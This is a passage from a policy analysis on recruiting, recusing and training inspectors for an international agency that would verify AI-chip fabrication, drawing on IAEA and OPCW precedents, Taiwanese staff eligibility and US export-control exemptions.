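A ban on salary top-ups from companies would deter the best-paid engineers unless the agency paid them more itself. The extra pay for 35 specialists would cost $1.75 million a year, a small price for ensuring that no company pays part of an inspector's salary. Deferred bonuses need a separate rule. If SK Hynix agreed to pay departing engineers the part of their profit share that it normally holds back for two years, the agency should insist that they receive it before they start.

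Secrecy undertakings also deter few recruits, since almost every fab engineer has already signed one. But hardly anyone would become an inspector if a leak could make them personally liable for a sum as large as the one in the Taiwanese case. AFP reports that the court ordered Tokyo Electron's subsidiary to pay TSMC NT$100 million, or about $3.2 million, while Taiwan News describes a single fine of NT$150 million and says the court suspended its enforcement for three years. The agency should therefore insure itself and compensate companies directly, unlike the OPCW, and reserve dismissal and prosecution for people who leak on purpose.

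A cooling-off period after service would stop inspectors from taking fresh secrets straight to a competitor. It would have to cover all chipmakers and toolmakers, including an inspector's old employer. If it covered only the companies an inspector had recently inspected, the engineer from Samsung could go straight back there. Over several years she would probably inspect every large chipmaker except Samsung, so Samsung would be the only one free to hire her, and it is the company the others would least like her to join.

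The agency could make that tolerable by paying her for the year. If three of the 18 specialists left each year, paying each a P-3 inspector's $107,000 would cost about $320,000 a year. Recruits would want a guarantee that this money was safe, because an agency can shrink suddenly. Dismissals in 2025 left the CHIPS office with 14 percent of its original staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk ally leading CHIPS Act office purge*. If another 10 percent of candidates still refused, 162 would remain.

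A cooling-off period before service shrinks the pool of candidates much more. Few people in their thirties or forties can leave a fab and wait two years without pay for a job at an agency. If 70 percent of the 162 refused, 49 would remain. If governments then objected to half, the agency would have about 24 candidates, compared with 81 without the waiting period. That would be enough to fill 18 specialist posts, with little choice among candidates, but not enough to fill 35.

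The agency could pay recruits while they waited. For 18 people at $107,000 a year, two years would cost almost $3.9 million. That is affordable, but the recruits' knowledge would become less current as they waited, and some factories might stand idle until the recruits were ready.

Recusal does not rule out any recruits. The former Samsung engineer could start at once and stay away from Samsung's fabs, but her friends there could still be a problem long after she left. The Seoul High Court has upheld a three-year sentence for Samsung's former patent chief, who obtained confidential papers from an employee still at the company and used them to sue it. The papers contained legal strategy, not production recipes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Former Samsung executive gets 3-year prison term for leaking trade secrets*, but an old colleague could pass on either. Recusal also leaves the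 agency with fewer people to send to each fab.

### Who could enter whose fabs?

Suppose the agency's 18 process specialists came from six chipmakers. In the first case, three came from each company. In the second, nine came from TSMC, two each from Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron, and one from SMIC.

The table compares two recusal rules. The narrow rule keeps specialists out of their former employer's fabs, and the broad rule also keeps them out of its direct rivals' fabs. For simplicity, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC count as rivals in processors, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as rivals in memory. Each number is how many of the 18 could enter that company's fabs.

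| Fab owner | Three from each, narrow rule | Three from each, broad rule | Nine from TSMC, narrow rule | Nine from TSMC, broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 15 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Samsung | 15 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Intel | 15 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| SMIC | 15 | 6 | 17 | 4 |
| SK Hynix | 15 | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| Micron | 15 | 9 | 16 | 12 |

The broad rule is unworkable because nobody could inspect Samsung, which makes both processors and memory and so competes with all five other companies. The six people who could enter TSMC's fabs in the first case would all come from memory makers, so they would be the least likely to know what a normal processor line looks like.

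The narrow rule works well if recruits come evenly from the six companies. If half come from TSMC, they can end up doing most of the specialist work at the other companies' sites. In the earlier illustrative case, 30 sites needed 1,800 specialist days a year, which 18 specialists supplied by working 100 field days each. If TSMC owns ten of the sites, those ten need 600 days, all from the nine specialists who never worked for TSMC. Those nine have only 300 days left for the other 20 sites, which need 1,200. Former TSMC engineers would have to supply the remaining 900 days, three-quarters of the specialist work at those sites.

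If TSMC owned 15 of the 30 sites, its former engineers would do all the specialist work at the other 15. If it owned more, there would be too few other specialists to inspect its sites. In general, if every site needs the same amount of work and the specialists have no spare time, a company's share of the sites plus the share of specialists who used to work for it can't exceed 100 percent.

Individual skills would run short sooner. Suppose six of the 18 specialists know lithography and five of those six came from TSMC. Only the sixth could inspect TSMC, whose ten sites would need 120 visits a year. At five days per visit, that specialist could make 20 visits a year, leaving the other 100 without a lithography specialist.

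The agency could limit how many specialists it hired from any one company. If half of the 24 candidates who remained under the two-year waiting period came from TSMC, a limit of a quarter of the 18 posts would allow the agency to hire four of them. Even if it hired all 12 of the other candidates, it would fill only 16 posts. A limit of one-third would allow just enough hires to fill all 18. With 81 candidates, the agency could easily fill the posts under either limit.

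Specialists can have worked for more companies than the table assumes. The man convicted in Rotterdam had worked for several semiconductor companies between 2015 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). If each of the 18 specialists had worked for two of the six chipmakers, with past employment spread evenly among them, conflicts would rule out six inspectors for each company instead of three. The agency could limit this by counting only employers from the past five years.

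A different rule makes sense for field service engineers, who should be kept out of only the fabs where they used to work. Recusing former ASML engineers from all of the company's customers would leave them almost no fabs to inspect, but an engineer who spent eight years in one TSMC fab is nearly as close to its staff as a TSMC employee is.

### Strict rules or loose ones?

Strict rules on waiting periods and shareholdings suit people who have already left the industry. A retired engineer loses nothing by waiting two years, and an academic may have no shares to sell. But an inspector who waits two years and then serves for seven will have been away from production for nine years by the end, or three to four generations of technology. Looser rules would let the agency hire engineers straight from the newest fabs, but those fabs' competitors would then have good reason to hide things from these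 inspectors.

Old knowledge would often be good enough. Rework has followed much the same logic for decades, so a retired DUV engineer could probably tell that the scrap record in the car-chip fab was false. The dilemma is worst at the newest fabs, because their secrets are the most valuable and an engineer who retired years ago would be least able to judge whether a scrap rate there was normal.

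The agency could limit what each person sees. A former Samsung engineer might write the program that checks TSMC's logs without ever seeing the logs. The program would run on a computer inside TSMC's building and report only what it flagged, for example that 1,000 wafers had gone back to the scanner after etching, with a different mask. An inspector who had never worked for a rival would then examine those wafers' records. TSMC would reveal only a small part of its recipe. However, the second inspector would still have to understand that part, and an owner who knew what the program looked for could try to write logs that would pass.

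The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar arrangement called managed access. During some inspections, a plant's managers may cover equipment or switch off screens that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but they must make a reasonable effort to show compliance in another way. A fab owner who was cheating could abuse such a rule by calling everything a trade secret. A compute treaty would need to set a deadline for the owner to offer other evidence and specify what happens if that evidence is unconvincing.

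The agency could also use TSMC's own former engineers. They already know its secrets, so TSMC would have less to fear from them than from anyone who came from Samsung, and they would know best where its managers might hide wafers. Other governments would worry that they were still loyal to the company. Recusing them from TSMC inspections would address that worry, but the agency would lose the use of their knowledge. It could instead keep them at headquarters, where they would suggest what to check at TSMC while someone else interpreted the findings. They might leave out the best hiding place, but the inspectors would be no worse off than if nobody had asked them.

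## Training inspectors for chip factories

The agency would have to train both the chip engineers and the nuclear inspectors it recruited. A former Samsung engineer could read a scanner log on her first day, but she wouldn't know which records the treaty entitled her to see, or how to write a finding that would stand up when the fab's owner disputed it. A former nuclear inspector would know those things but might never have seen a scanner. The agency could copy much of its inspection training from the IAEA, which has had a section for training inspectors since 1980. Teaching people about fabs would be harder, because the best places to learn belong to the companies under inspection.

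### How the IAEA trains its inspectors

New IAEA inspectors start with the six-month, ten-module Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards. Eleven completed it in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), and another eleven started in March 2025.

The course teaches them to audit a plant's records, use seals and cameras, measure nuclear material, and look around the plant. In his slides for one module, Zahradnik expects an inspector to follow the process in front of her, compare it with the state's declaration, and ask about anything unclear. He warns that this "challenges your professional competence".

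Inspectors would learn less by looking around in a fab, because automated carriers move the wafers between machines in closed pods. Even an inspector who walks the length of the production floor sees very little of the process. She would do most of her observing through the fab's own database, so the chip agency's course would have to teach inspectors how to do this.

Recruits then practise at a working plant. The IAEA regularly uses Dukovany, a Czech nuclear power station close to Vienna, where the exercises barely restrict normal operation, according to ČEZ's *International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors trained at Dukovany* (2025). In the exercise as the IAEA described it in 2001, trainees audited the plant's records, checked its fresh and spent fuel, and wrote up their findings as they would after a real inspection.

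After that they worked in the field with more experienced colleagues. Within a year or two they took further courses on measurement and on more complicated plants, such as those that handle nuclear material in bulk. One course, "Enhanced Observational Skills", trained inspectors to notice and remember what they saw. Chipmakers would probably prefer that the new agency not teach this course.

The IAEA's introductory course has grown from ten weeks in 2001 to three months around 2010 and six months now. A chip agency that needed inspectors quickly could probably train them in three months, since they would not need to learn about radiation instruments or the nuclear fuel cycle. They would still need some safety training, because fabs use toxic and flammable gases. The IAEA is asking member states to help it design a basic module on industrial safety.

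Member states provide much of the IAEA's training. The agency ran 78 courses for safeguards staff in the year to June 2025, counting repeats, and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities. It says these courses rely heavily on buildings and staff lent by states. Governments can arrange this fairly easily when they own or license the plants, but a chip inspection agency would usually have to ask a private company for time on a production line.

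### What national laboratories teach

Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, teaches inspectors to measure nuclear material without damaging it. Summerscales (2026), in *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*, says that every new IAEA inspector since 1980 has had to take a two-week course there in their first year. Trainees measure real plutonium and uranium, and some of their teachers developed the instruments they use. Staff have also cut open a detector to show trainees how it works.

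Los Alamos National Laboratory has 19 people teaching its safeguards courses, most of which take three to five days. For 2026, for example, its *Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program* lists five-day courses on the fundamentals of measurement and a three-day course on calorimetry, which estimates the amount of plutonium from the heat it gives off.

Los Alamos teaches foreign trainees in a separate building, which spares them hours of security checks each day. A chip agency should also use a separate building, because students at a training laboratory inside a working fab would have to stay away from most of what they had come to see.

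Oak Ridge, another American national laboratory, has specialised in teaching inspectors about uranium enrichment. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (2019), a training manual for the IAEA, explains that recruits need extra help because the introductory course has no time to teach basic nuclear technology, and someone who has spent a career on one kind of plant may know little about another. The manual also has a glossary for inspectors who learned the technical terms in another language. A similar glossary of chipmaking terms would be just as useful to a Korean engineer reading a Chinese fab's records in English translation.

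The courses on enrichment are short. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has offered a one-week course on accounting for nuclear material at enrichment plants, and the IAEA held a five-day course on safeguards at these plants in Vienna in 1988. Inspectors have had access to manuals and week-long courses for decades, yet the IAEA's safeguards department still wants more expertise on centrifuge plants. A week of training may be enough for an inspector to follow an operator's explanation, but probably not to tell when it is wrong.

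### Trainees from countries without the industry

The IAEA also runs a traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals, aimed especially at states with little or no nuclear fuel cycle. The IAEA's *Safeguards training* says the traineeship lasts ten months, but the 2024 course took nine, and the IAEA (2026) expects the one starting in February 2027 to take about eight. Governments nominate the candidates. Trainees get practical instruction, mentoring and time at nuclear facilities, and many are expected to apply this training in their national safeguards authorities.

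The programme is small. It has had 191 participants from 75 states since 1983, an average of between four and five a year. The 2024 course had eight, from countries including Togo, Jordan and the Philippines.

A similar traineeship would suit a chip agency better than one would expect from these numbers. A graduate from Togo has probably never worked for a chipmaker, so she could inspect any fab without the recusals that a former TSMC or Samsung engineer would need. She could become a good generalist in less than a year, though she would not become a process specialist. Some governments would also worry that her new knowledge of chipmaking might spread.

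### Two routes for fab inspectors

The IAEA can train recruits as inspectors in six months because they already know a lot. In 2001 it wanted P-3 recruits to have at least six years of relevant experience and P-4 recruits to have at least ten, preferably in running nuclear facilities. An engineer with six years in a fab would have similar advantages, so six months seems a cautious estimate of how long she would need to train as an inspector.

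The best evidence of how long a generalist would need to learn to make chips comes from the industry's own training. ASML's new field engineers take three to six months to learn even simple maintenance. TSMC sent many of the first engineers it hired for its Arizona fab to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months. Community colleges near Phoenix offer a ten-day course that prepares people for entry-level technician jobs. The course would help a generalist behave properly in a cleanroom and understand what the machines are for, but not much more.

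The timetables below are estimates. The six-month course comes from the IAEA, and the fifteen-month fab placement comes from the middle of TSMC's range. The lengths of the other stages are guesses.

| Months after joining | Engineer learning to inspect | Generalist learning chip production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Treaty rights, audits, seals, sampling, interviews, report writing | The same course |
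| 7 to 9 | Supervised visits to fabs | Cleanroom basics, then each production step on a research line |
| 10 to 12 | Inspects, with short courses on unfamiliar steps | Supervised visits as a generalist |
| 13 to 27 | Inspects | Works as a trainee engineer in a fab |
| From 28 | Inspects | Inspects as a junior process specialist |

The generalist would still be a beginner in month 28. TSMC's training prepares people to run a process under the supervision of someone who knows it better, whereas an inspector may have to contradict that person. She would need to have seen many real scrapped batches to notice that a fab had made one up. Three years in production might be a more realistic minimum, for a total of four years.

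Under a seven-year tenure cap, even the 27-month version is a poor use of her time, because she would spend 27 of her 84 months in training, compared with 9 for the engineer. She would also work for a chipmaker during that training, so the agency would be giving her a conflict of interest she didn't have before.

The second route makes more sense if the agency stops the training after the first year. Generalists would then know enough to follow a specialist's reasoning, run her software and recognise when to call her. European universities already offer similar training in nuclear safeguards, through a one-year master's course open to people without a nuclear background. It combines eight months of online study, six weeks in a laboratory and three months of project work (World Nuclear News, *ENEN launches Master's course on nuclear safeguards*, 2021). A similar course on chips could train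 generalists before the agency hired them, and national governments could employ its graduates too.

Engineers would also need training. A lithography engineer may know little about stacking memory or packaging processors, and she has probably never interviewed anyone who wanted to mislead her. The short courses in months 10 to 12 could cover the technical subjects. Interviewing takes practice, and former auditors or customs investigators could teach it better than other engineers could.

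### Where trainees could practise

The closest nuclear precedent for a training fab is a decommissioned centrifuge plant at Capenhurst in England, which the enrichment company Urenco has turned into a centre for training inspectors and testing their equipment. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* describes it as the only facility of its kind in the world. The governments of Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States support it, and Urenco expected it to be fully operational in 2025.

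The IAEA inspects Urenco's plants, so even this centre depends on an inspected company. That may not matter much for centrifuges, because inspectors can check the uranium's enrichment with their own instruments. It would matter more in a fab, where inspectors rely heavily on their sense of what is normal. If a chipmaker taught trainees that scrapping 4 percent of wafers was ordinary when the real figure was 2 percent, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month could hide 400 wafers a month. The agency could reduce this risk by sending each trainee to fabs with different owners, and reduce it further by having trainees learn the basics elsewhere first.

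Research fabs offer the widest range of equipment. Imec in Belgium and the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State both have EUV scanners and process the same 300-millimetre wafers as commercial plants. Trainees could watch engineers load a mask, see what a scanner records when an exposure goes wrong, and follow a wafer through several steps. They could not learn how often an EUV scanner breaks down when a commercial plant runs it day and night, or how many wafers such a plant normally loses. Both centres also work closely with chipmakers and toolmakers, so the agency would have to pay for its own time on the machines and choose its own teachers.

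University cleanrooms are more independent and much cheaper. Cornell and the University of California, Santa Barbara, for example, have DUV lithography machines from ASML's old PAS 5500 series. A trainee there could coat a wafer, expose it, deliberately misalign a layer, strip off the film and try again. A week of practice would teach her far more about rework than a lecture could. But university users often carry small wafers by hand and may process only a few in a day. The cleanrooms also don't have EUV scanners or a factory database with millions of entries to search.

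If the agency owned a retired scanner, it could take the machine apart, as Los Alamos did with its detector. Instructors could swap nameplates, reset a clock or replace a worn laser part, then see whether trainees noticed. Finding a scanner might take a while, because nearly all PAS 5500 machines are still in use and the agency might have to outbid a working fab. The agency would also need a cleanroom and someone to maintain the machine, most obviously ASML.

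Buying a retired EUV scanner is much less realistic. New ones cost more than $200 million, and even the oldest production machines are too valuable for their owners to give up. Trainees would also learn little from an old one about the throughput of current models.

Simulators would do the most to prepare inspectors to spot false records. Researchers have already published simulation models of whole fabs, such as the SMT2020 testbed, in which virtual wafers queue for machines, go through hundreds of steps and wait while machines are repaired. The agency could use one to generate a year of records for an imaginary fab. Experienced engineers would then hide the production of 1,000 AI wafers in those records, and trainees would try to detect it. This exercise needs no cleanroom and reveals no company's recipe. It would also provide the missing evidence on how well a generalist with AI software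 performs compared with a specialist.

A simulator can teach only the faults and tricks its designers thought of. Its EUV data would be the weakest part because ASML and its customers keep most real failure records private. Trainees might become very good at spotting tricks devised by the agency's own engineers but miss something simpler in a real fab.

An inspector cannot learn at any of these sites how a current EUV production line runs in an ordinary month. The agency would have to hire people who had recently worked on one, or persuade a chipmaker to accept trainees.

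### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly chip engineers' knowledge goes out of date after they leave a fab. It must depend on the kind of knowledge. What a retired DUV engineer knows about rework would stay useful for many years, but scrap rates and recipes change with each generation of chips. TSMC began volume production with a new type of transistor at the end of 2025, and an engineer who left the company in 2024 would have little experience of how much loss is normal in making it.

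For a rough estimate, suppose a new generation of chip technology arrives every two and a half years and makes a third of an engineer's knowledge of normal production out of date. After a full seven-year term as an inspector, 32 percent of that knowledge would still be current. If a two-year waiting period came before the term, the figure would be 23 percent. The one-third figure is a guess, but even if each generation made only a quarter of the knowledge out of date, just 45 percent would still be current after seven years.

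This calculation leaves out what inspectors learn at work, which could be a great deal. A specialist with 100 field days a year would make 20 five-day visits, to fabs with several owners. She would see current scrap rates and maintenance records that no engineer at a single company sees. After three years, she might understand normal production better than she did when she left Samsung. Her practical skills would benefit less, because inspectors watch other people run the machines, and she would learn little about any fab the agency had recused her from inspecting.

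Refresher training could fill some of the gaps, but it would reduce the time specialists spend in the field. The illustrative case needs 1,800 specialist days a year. The table shows how many specialists the agency would need to supply those days if every day of training replaced a day in the field. A three-month placement in a research fab counts as 60 working days, or 20 a year when spread over three years.

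| Refresher training for each specialist | Specialists needed at 100 field days | Specialists needed at 52 field days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 35 |
| Five days a year | 19 | 39 |
| Ten days a year | 20 | 43 |
| Three months every three years | 23 | 57 |

The last column is too pessimistic, because an inspector who spends only 52 days in the field has plenty of office days to use for training instead. Five to ten days of training a year looks manageable in either case. That would be enough for two or three courses as long as those at Los Alamos, perhaps one on a new scanner and one on tricks that inspectors had discovered since the previous year. The three-month placement costs far more and would teach research practice, so the agency might do better to use the money to hire someone from a production fab.

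### From signature to the first team

The table shows estimates of how many months it would take to field a qualified team after governments signed a treaty. The estimates assume that money is available on the day of signature, that the team's process specialists are experienced engineers, and that states approve the inspectors during training.

| Stage | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
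| Appoint a head and a recruitment staff | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Advertise, choose recruits and wait for them to leave their jobs | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Introductory course | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Supervised visits | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 21 | 30 |

The nine months for recruitment roughly match the IAEA's timing, since it advertised in 2024 for a course that began in February or March 2025. The central case also assumes that staff can write the course during the first twelve months. The IAEA develops each course in five steps: working out what people need to learn, designing the course, writing the materials, teaching it and evaluating the results. It wants the training officers who do this work to have at least seven years of experience across research, industry and safeguards. Nobody has seven years' experience of teaching fab inspection, so the chip agency would probably have to pair a nuclear safeguards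 trainer with a lithography engineer.

Supervised visits pose a similar problem, because the first recruits would have no experienced fab inspectors to supervise them. Former IAEA or OPCW inspectors could lead those visits and check that the team was using its inspection rights properly, while the engineers assessed the fab. The first few inspections would be slow, and the agency should expect to repeat some of them.

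A two-year waiting period for people who had just left a chipmaker would add only 18 months to the central case, bringing the total to 39 months, because recruits could take the six-month course while they waited. Training a generalist to be a junior process specialist would also take 39 months from signature: 12 for hiring and 27 for training.

An intake of 11, the size of a recent IAEA class, would make two teams of four, with three people to spare. If each team made 20 visits a year, the two teams could inspect three sites every month. That would cover the two or three plants that run the process behind most AI chips, which are the obvious place to start, but it would leave out almost all the memory and packaging sites. Inspecting 30 sites at that rate would take 18 teams, or 72 inspectors. Training them in classes of 11 would take seven consecutive courses, or three and a half years.

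Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, fabs could not make AI chips until monitoring was in place, so 21 months of preparation could halt production for that long. Governments would be very reluctant to accept that. They might instead agree on temporary rules that let production continue while generalists with a few months' training counted scanners, sealed rejected chips and watched the loading docks until the specialists were ready. Some diversions would probably go unnoticed under these rules.

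Inspectors could begin training before a compute verification treaty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. A preparatory commission had begun training inspectors by then, and inspections started that June.

A government or university could write the introductory course and build the exercise with false records before a treaty exists, without access to anyone's fab. Courses are fairly cheap to provide once the materials exist. In July 2025 Britain signed a £45,400 contract, running until the following March, for training that included courses for new and senior IAEA inspectors (Find a Tender, 2025). Writing a fab course from scratch would cost more, but probably still less than a used scanner.

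## Nationality balance and access to controlled technology

Governments would pay close attention to whose citizens the agency trained. Countries that fund an international body expect some of its jobs, and inspectors would have access to other countries' most valuable factories. The same government might therefore press the agency both to hire from more countries and to keep certain nationalities away from certain machines.

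### Who gets the jobs at the IAEA

Under Article VII.D of the IAEA's Statute, the "paramount consideration" in hiring is to secure "the highest standards of efficiency, technical competence, and integrity". Subject to that, the agency must pay due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting from as wide a range of countries as possible. On a strict reading, the agency can use nationality to choose between candidates who could do the job, but not to justify hiring someone who couldn't.

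IAEA member states still press for more posts for their nationals. According to the agency's 2025 staffing report, its General Conference has asked the Director General to hire more people from developing countries and from members with few or no staff, including for "Professional posts requiring specific skills". Members of a compute verification agency would probably want a share of its specialist posts too.

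In June 2025 the IAEA's 1,136 regular professional staff came from 108 of its 180 member states. The table shows how many came from the places that matter most for advanced chips, and how many inspectors each would supply if a corps of 72 had the same mix of nationalities. The staff figures cover every department, so the mix among IAEA inspectors may differ.

| Place | IAEA professional staff | Inspectors out of 72, at the same share | Main chip companies |
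|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | 6.2 | Intel, Micron |
| China | 39 | 2.5 | SMIC, CXMT |
| Japan | 21 | 1.3 | Kioxia, Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon |
| South Korea | 17 | 1.1 | Samsung, SK Hynix |
| Netherlands | 8 | 0.5 | ASML |
| Taiwan | None listed | 0 | TSMC |

The five countries in the table that have staff at the IAEA account for 16 percent of its staff. At the same share, they would supply about 12 of the verification agency's 72 inspectors, including generalists, but the agency needs 18 process specialists. Belgium could provide a few from imec, and Ireland and Israel a few from Intel's fabs there, but most of the specialists would have to come from the places in the table.

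The IAEA also compares each region's staff with its share of the regular budget. By that measure, the Far East, with about 91 staff, was 52 people short, and North America was 31 short. The IAEA had sent recruiters, in person or online, to China, Japan, South Korea and the United States during the previous two years, so a lack of publicity can't fully explain the shortfall. If East Asian engineers don't want to move to Vienna, a chip verification agency based there would also struggle to recruit the people it needs most.

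### Could the agency hire Taiwanese engineers?

Taiwan belongs to neither the UN nor the IAEA. Whether a UN-type agency could hire its citizens depends on the wording of the agency's rules and, to some extent, on who applies them.

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest wording, allowing only citizens of member states to serve as inspectors or in other professional and clerical posts. Taiwan hasn't joined the convention but China has, so a Taiwanese engineer could qualify only if the organisation treated her as a Chinese citizen. Article VII.D of the IAEA's Statute has no such restriction, and an IAEA vacancy notice rules out arbitrary distinctions by nationality. An IAEA recruitment brochure (2015) described the agency's professional staff as experts "from the Member States", but didn't make this a requirement.

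The United Nations' *Determination or change of nationality* (2025) tells personnel officers to record one nationality for each employee. If an employee holds passports from several member states, the officers choose the state to which the employee has the closest ties. The guideline doesn't mention Taiwan, but the UN's legal office has moved towards Beijing's position that Taiwan is a province of China, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 and Limits on Taiwan's Access*.

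UN offices have treated Taiwanese visitors inconsistently. In 2017, internal guidelines at the UN in Geneva apparently accepted a Taiwanese passport if the visitor also had the permit that China issues to Taiwanese travellers. The following year, UN headquarters turned away a journalist who had both because he had no Chinese passport. *Is China running the UN?* (Horton, 2023) reports that a UN spokesman said in 2023 that the headquarters was open to people with identification from member states. A Taiwanese inspector employed by the UN could do little of her job if she were refused entry to its buildings.

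The World Bank offers better evidence, because its dispute was about staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2019) reproduced a question alleging that the bank made Taiwanese staff and consultants accept Chinese passports. The bank's president did not address the question at the staff meeting that followed. Within weeks, the bank expressed regret and changed its hiring rules. According to Axios' *World Bank changes hiring rules* (2020), the rules now give preference to nationals of member states but do not bar others, whereas the International Monetary Fund does bar them.

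An opinion article in Taiwan Sentinel argues that Taiwanese people can't join the UN's professional staff unless they accept Chinese citizenship, and that many Taiwanese interns register as "Stateless". Some UN bodies are less strict. APCICT, a UN training centre in South Korea, accepts interns from non-member states, according to its *F.A.Q*. But a UNESCO-affiliated physics centre in Italy barred a Taiwanese doctoral student at Stanford from an online winter school, citing UN rules (Times Higher Education's *Taiwanese scholars slip through cracks of UN rules on China* (2020)). A chip agency could have the same problem admitting Taiwanese people to its training course.

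A Taiwanese engineer therefore couldn't count on getting a job at an agency inside the UN system. Accepting a Chinese passport would be a poor solution, because Taiwan revokes the household registration and voting rights of people who take one.

### What excluding them would cost

Earlier estimates put the number of people who work with scanners at about 20,000. TSMC's roughly 2,500 lithography engineers and perhaps 3,500 ASML employees in Taiwan would make up 30 percent of them, though some of these people are not Taiwanese and the 3,500 is a guess at the relevant part of ASML's total for the island. If the pool of willing and eligible candidates had the same mix, excluding Taiwanese nationals would shrink it from 81 to about 57. If candidates also had to accept a two-year unpaid waiting period, the exclusion would shrink the pool from 24 to about 17, one fewer than the 18 specialists the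 agency needs. The true loss might be smaller, because both pools already assume that governments object to half the candidates, and China would probably object to many of the Taiwanese.

The agency would lose more in quality than in numbers, since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. Recusal would already keep former TSMC engineers out of TSMC's fabs, so their absence would matter most at Samsung's and Intel's. Those fabs also make processors, and an inspector from a memory maker would be less able to judge whether their scrap rates were normal. At headquarters, only the few foreigners who had worked at TSMC could suggest where it might hide wafers.

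Some people with the right experience hold passports from UN member states. They include American engineers whom TSMC has trained for its Arizona fab and Taiwanese engineers who have become American citizens. They might fill two or three posts, though probably not all the posts that Taiwanese nationals would have filled.

A new treaty could avoid most of the difficulty if its recruitment article covered "nationals or residents of any place where the agency inspects fabs", which would include Taiwan without calling it a state. Taiwan's membership in the World Trade Organization, alongside China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" offers some precedent for such wording. The World Bank's preference rule would be a weaker alternative, since managers could follow it and still never hire a Taiwanese applicant. Beijing might refuse either, but it also has an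 interest in having competent people inspect TSMC.

### Would inspectors spread chip technology?

According to the IAEA's *Professional staff*, the agency's rotation policy benefits member states because their nationals return home with expertise acquired at the agency. A chipmaker would probably see this as a risk, since returning inspectors could take knowledge of its technology with them.

With 72 inspectors and a seven-year limit on service, about ten people would leave the agency each year, two or three of them process specialists. By comparison, at an assumed departure rate of 3 percent, TSMC alone loses about 1,200 professional staff a year. A former inspector would know less than most of them about how to run a process, but she would have seen inside several companies' fabs, which few engineers have.

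The risk also depends on where an inspector goes afterwards. A former inspector from Togo could tell her government the sequence of TSMC's production steps, but the government could do almost nothing with the information because it has no fab, no scanners and no engineers to run them. The same information would be very useful to a company one or two generations behind TSMC. So countries with no chip industry are the safest source of inspectors, and the danger comes mostly from countries that have one and are trying to catch up, most obviously China.

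### How the IAEA has protected secrets

The IAEA has dealt with this problem at centrifuge plants since the early 1980s. The countries that owned the technology agreed with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a few times a year, within two hours of requesting access. Inspectors follow agreed routes, and the operator may cover sensitive equipment. These arrangements seem to have worked by limiting what every inspector saw, regardless of nationality.

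The most damaging known leak of centrifuge technology came from an industry employee, not an inspector. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, took designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor.

Nationality has affected which inspectors examine nuclear-weapon designs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states that have nuclear weapons from helping others get them, and an inspector who learned a design could take that knowledge home. In Iraq after 1991, the IAEA borrowed weapons experts from nuclear-armed states. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2004, the agency sealed the designs, and reportedly only experts from nuclear-armed states examined them.

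This rule would work badly for chips, because limiting the most sensitive records to people from countries with advanced fabs would mean showing those records to the owner's closest rivals. An American lithography engineer could learn a lot from TSMC's recipes that would help Intel, whereas a French weapons expert learned little of use to France from Libya's second-hand designs.

Baker thinks secrecy concerns about AI chips would be manageable if researchers developed inspection methods that protect private data, and he points out that states let inspectors work near sensitive nuclear information. He is thinking mainly of companies that use AI chips. An inspector at a data centre can count the chips without reading what is on them, but an inspector looking for 1,000 hidden wafers at a fab has to read the records that the fab wants to keep secret.

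Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried a more promising approach. They developed instruments that would measure plutonium from dismantled weapons inside a closed container and show the inspector only whether the plutonium had passed. They never put the instruments into regular use, partly because each side had to trust that nobody had tampered with them. A program that runs inside TSMC's building and reports only suspicious wafers would work in much the same way and need the same trust.

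### Showing controlled technology to a foreign inspector

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, such as a Chinese inspector visiting Intel's fab in Arizona, as an export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This is called a deemed export, and it can happen during a site visit or an oral briefing, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. The rule also applies to visiting technical experts and diplomats, but not to US permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

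An engineer who explained a controlled process to her could therefore need an export licence for China. If she had since become a British citizen, the law would generally treat the explanation as an export to Britain, even if her first country had let her keep its passport. Intel's managers might still worry about sharing the process with her.

American regulations contain two exemptions for international inspectors, both in *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The one for the IAEA covers equipment and software the agency needs for inspections, such as cameras sent to Vienna. It doesn't cover technology, which here means the knowledge of how to make or use something, so it wouldn't help the Chinese inspector.

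The exemption for chemical-weapons inspections is a much better model. It covers technology that the OPCW's inspectors learn in training, see at a site or hear in conversation. It also lets people use experience abroad that they gained in the United States, as a former Intel engineer would need to do to inspect a fab in South Korea. In return, the inspectors must strictly protect business secrets.

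The OPCW exemption does not cover samples that inspectors collect in the United States. If a chip agency copied the wording, it would have to test chips collected there in an American laboratory or apply for a licence to take them abroad. Testing them locally would be simpler, provided other governments trusted the laboratory.

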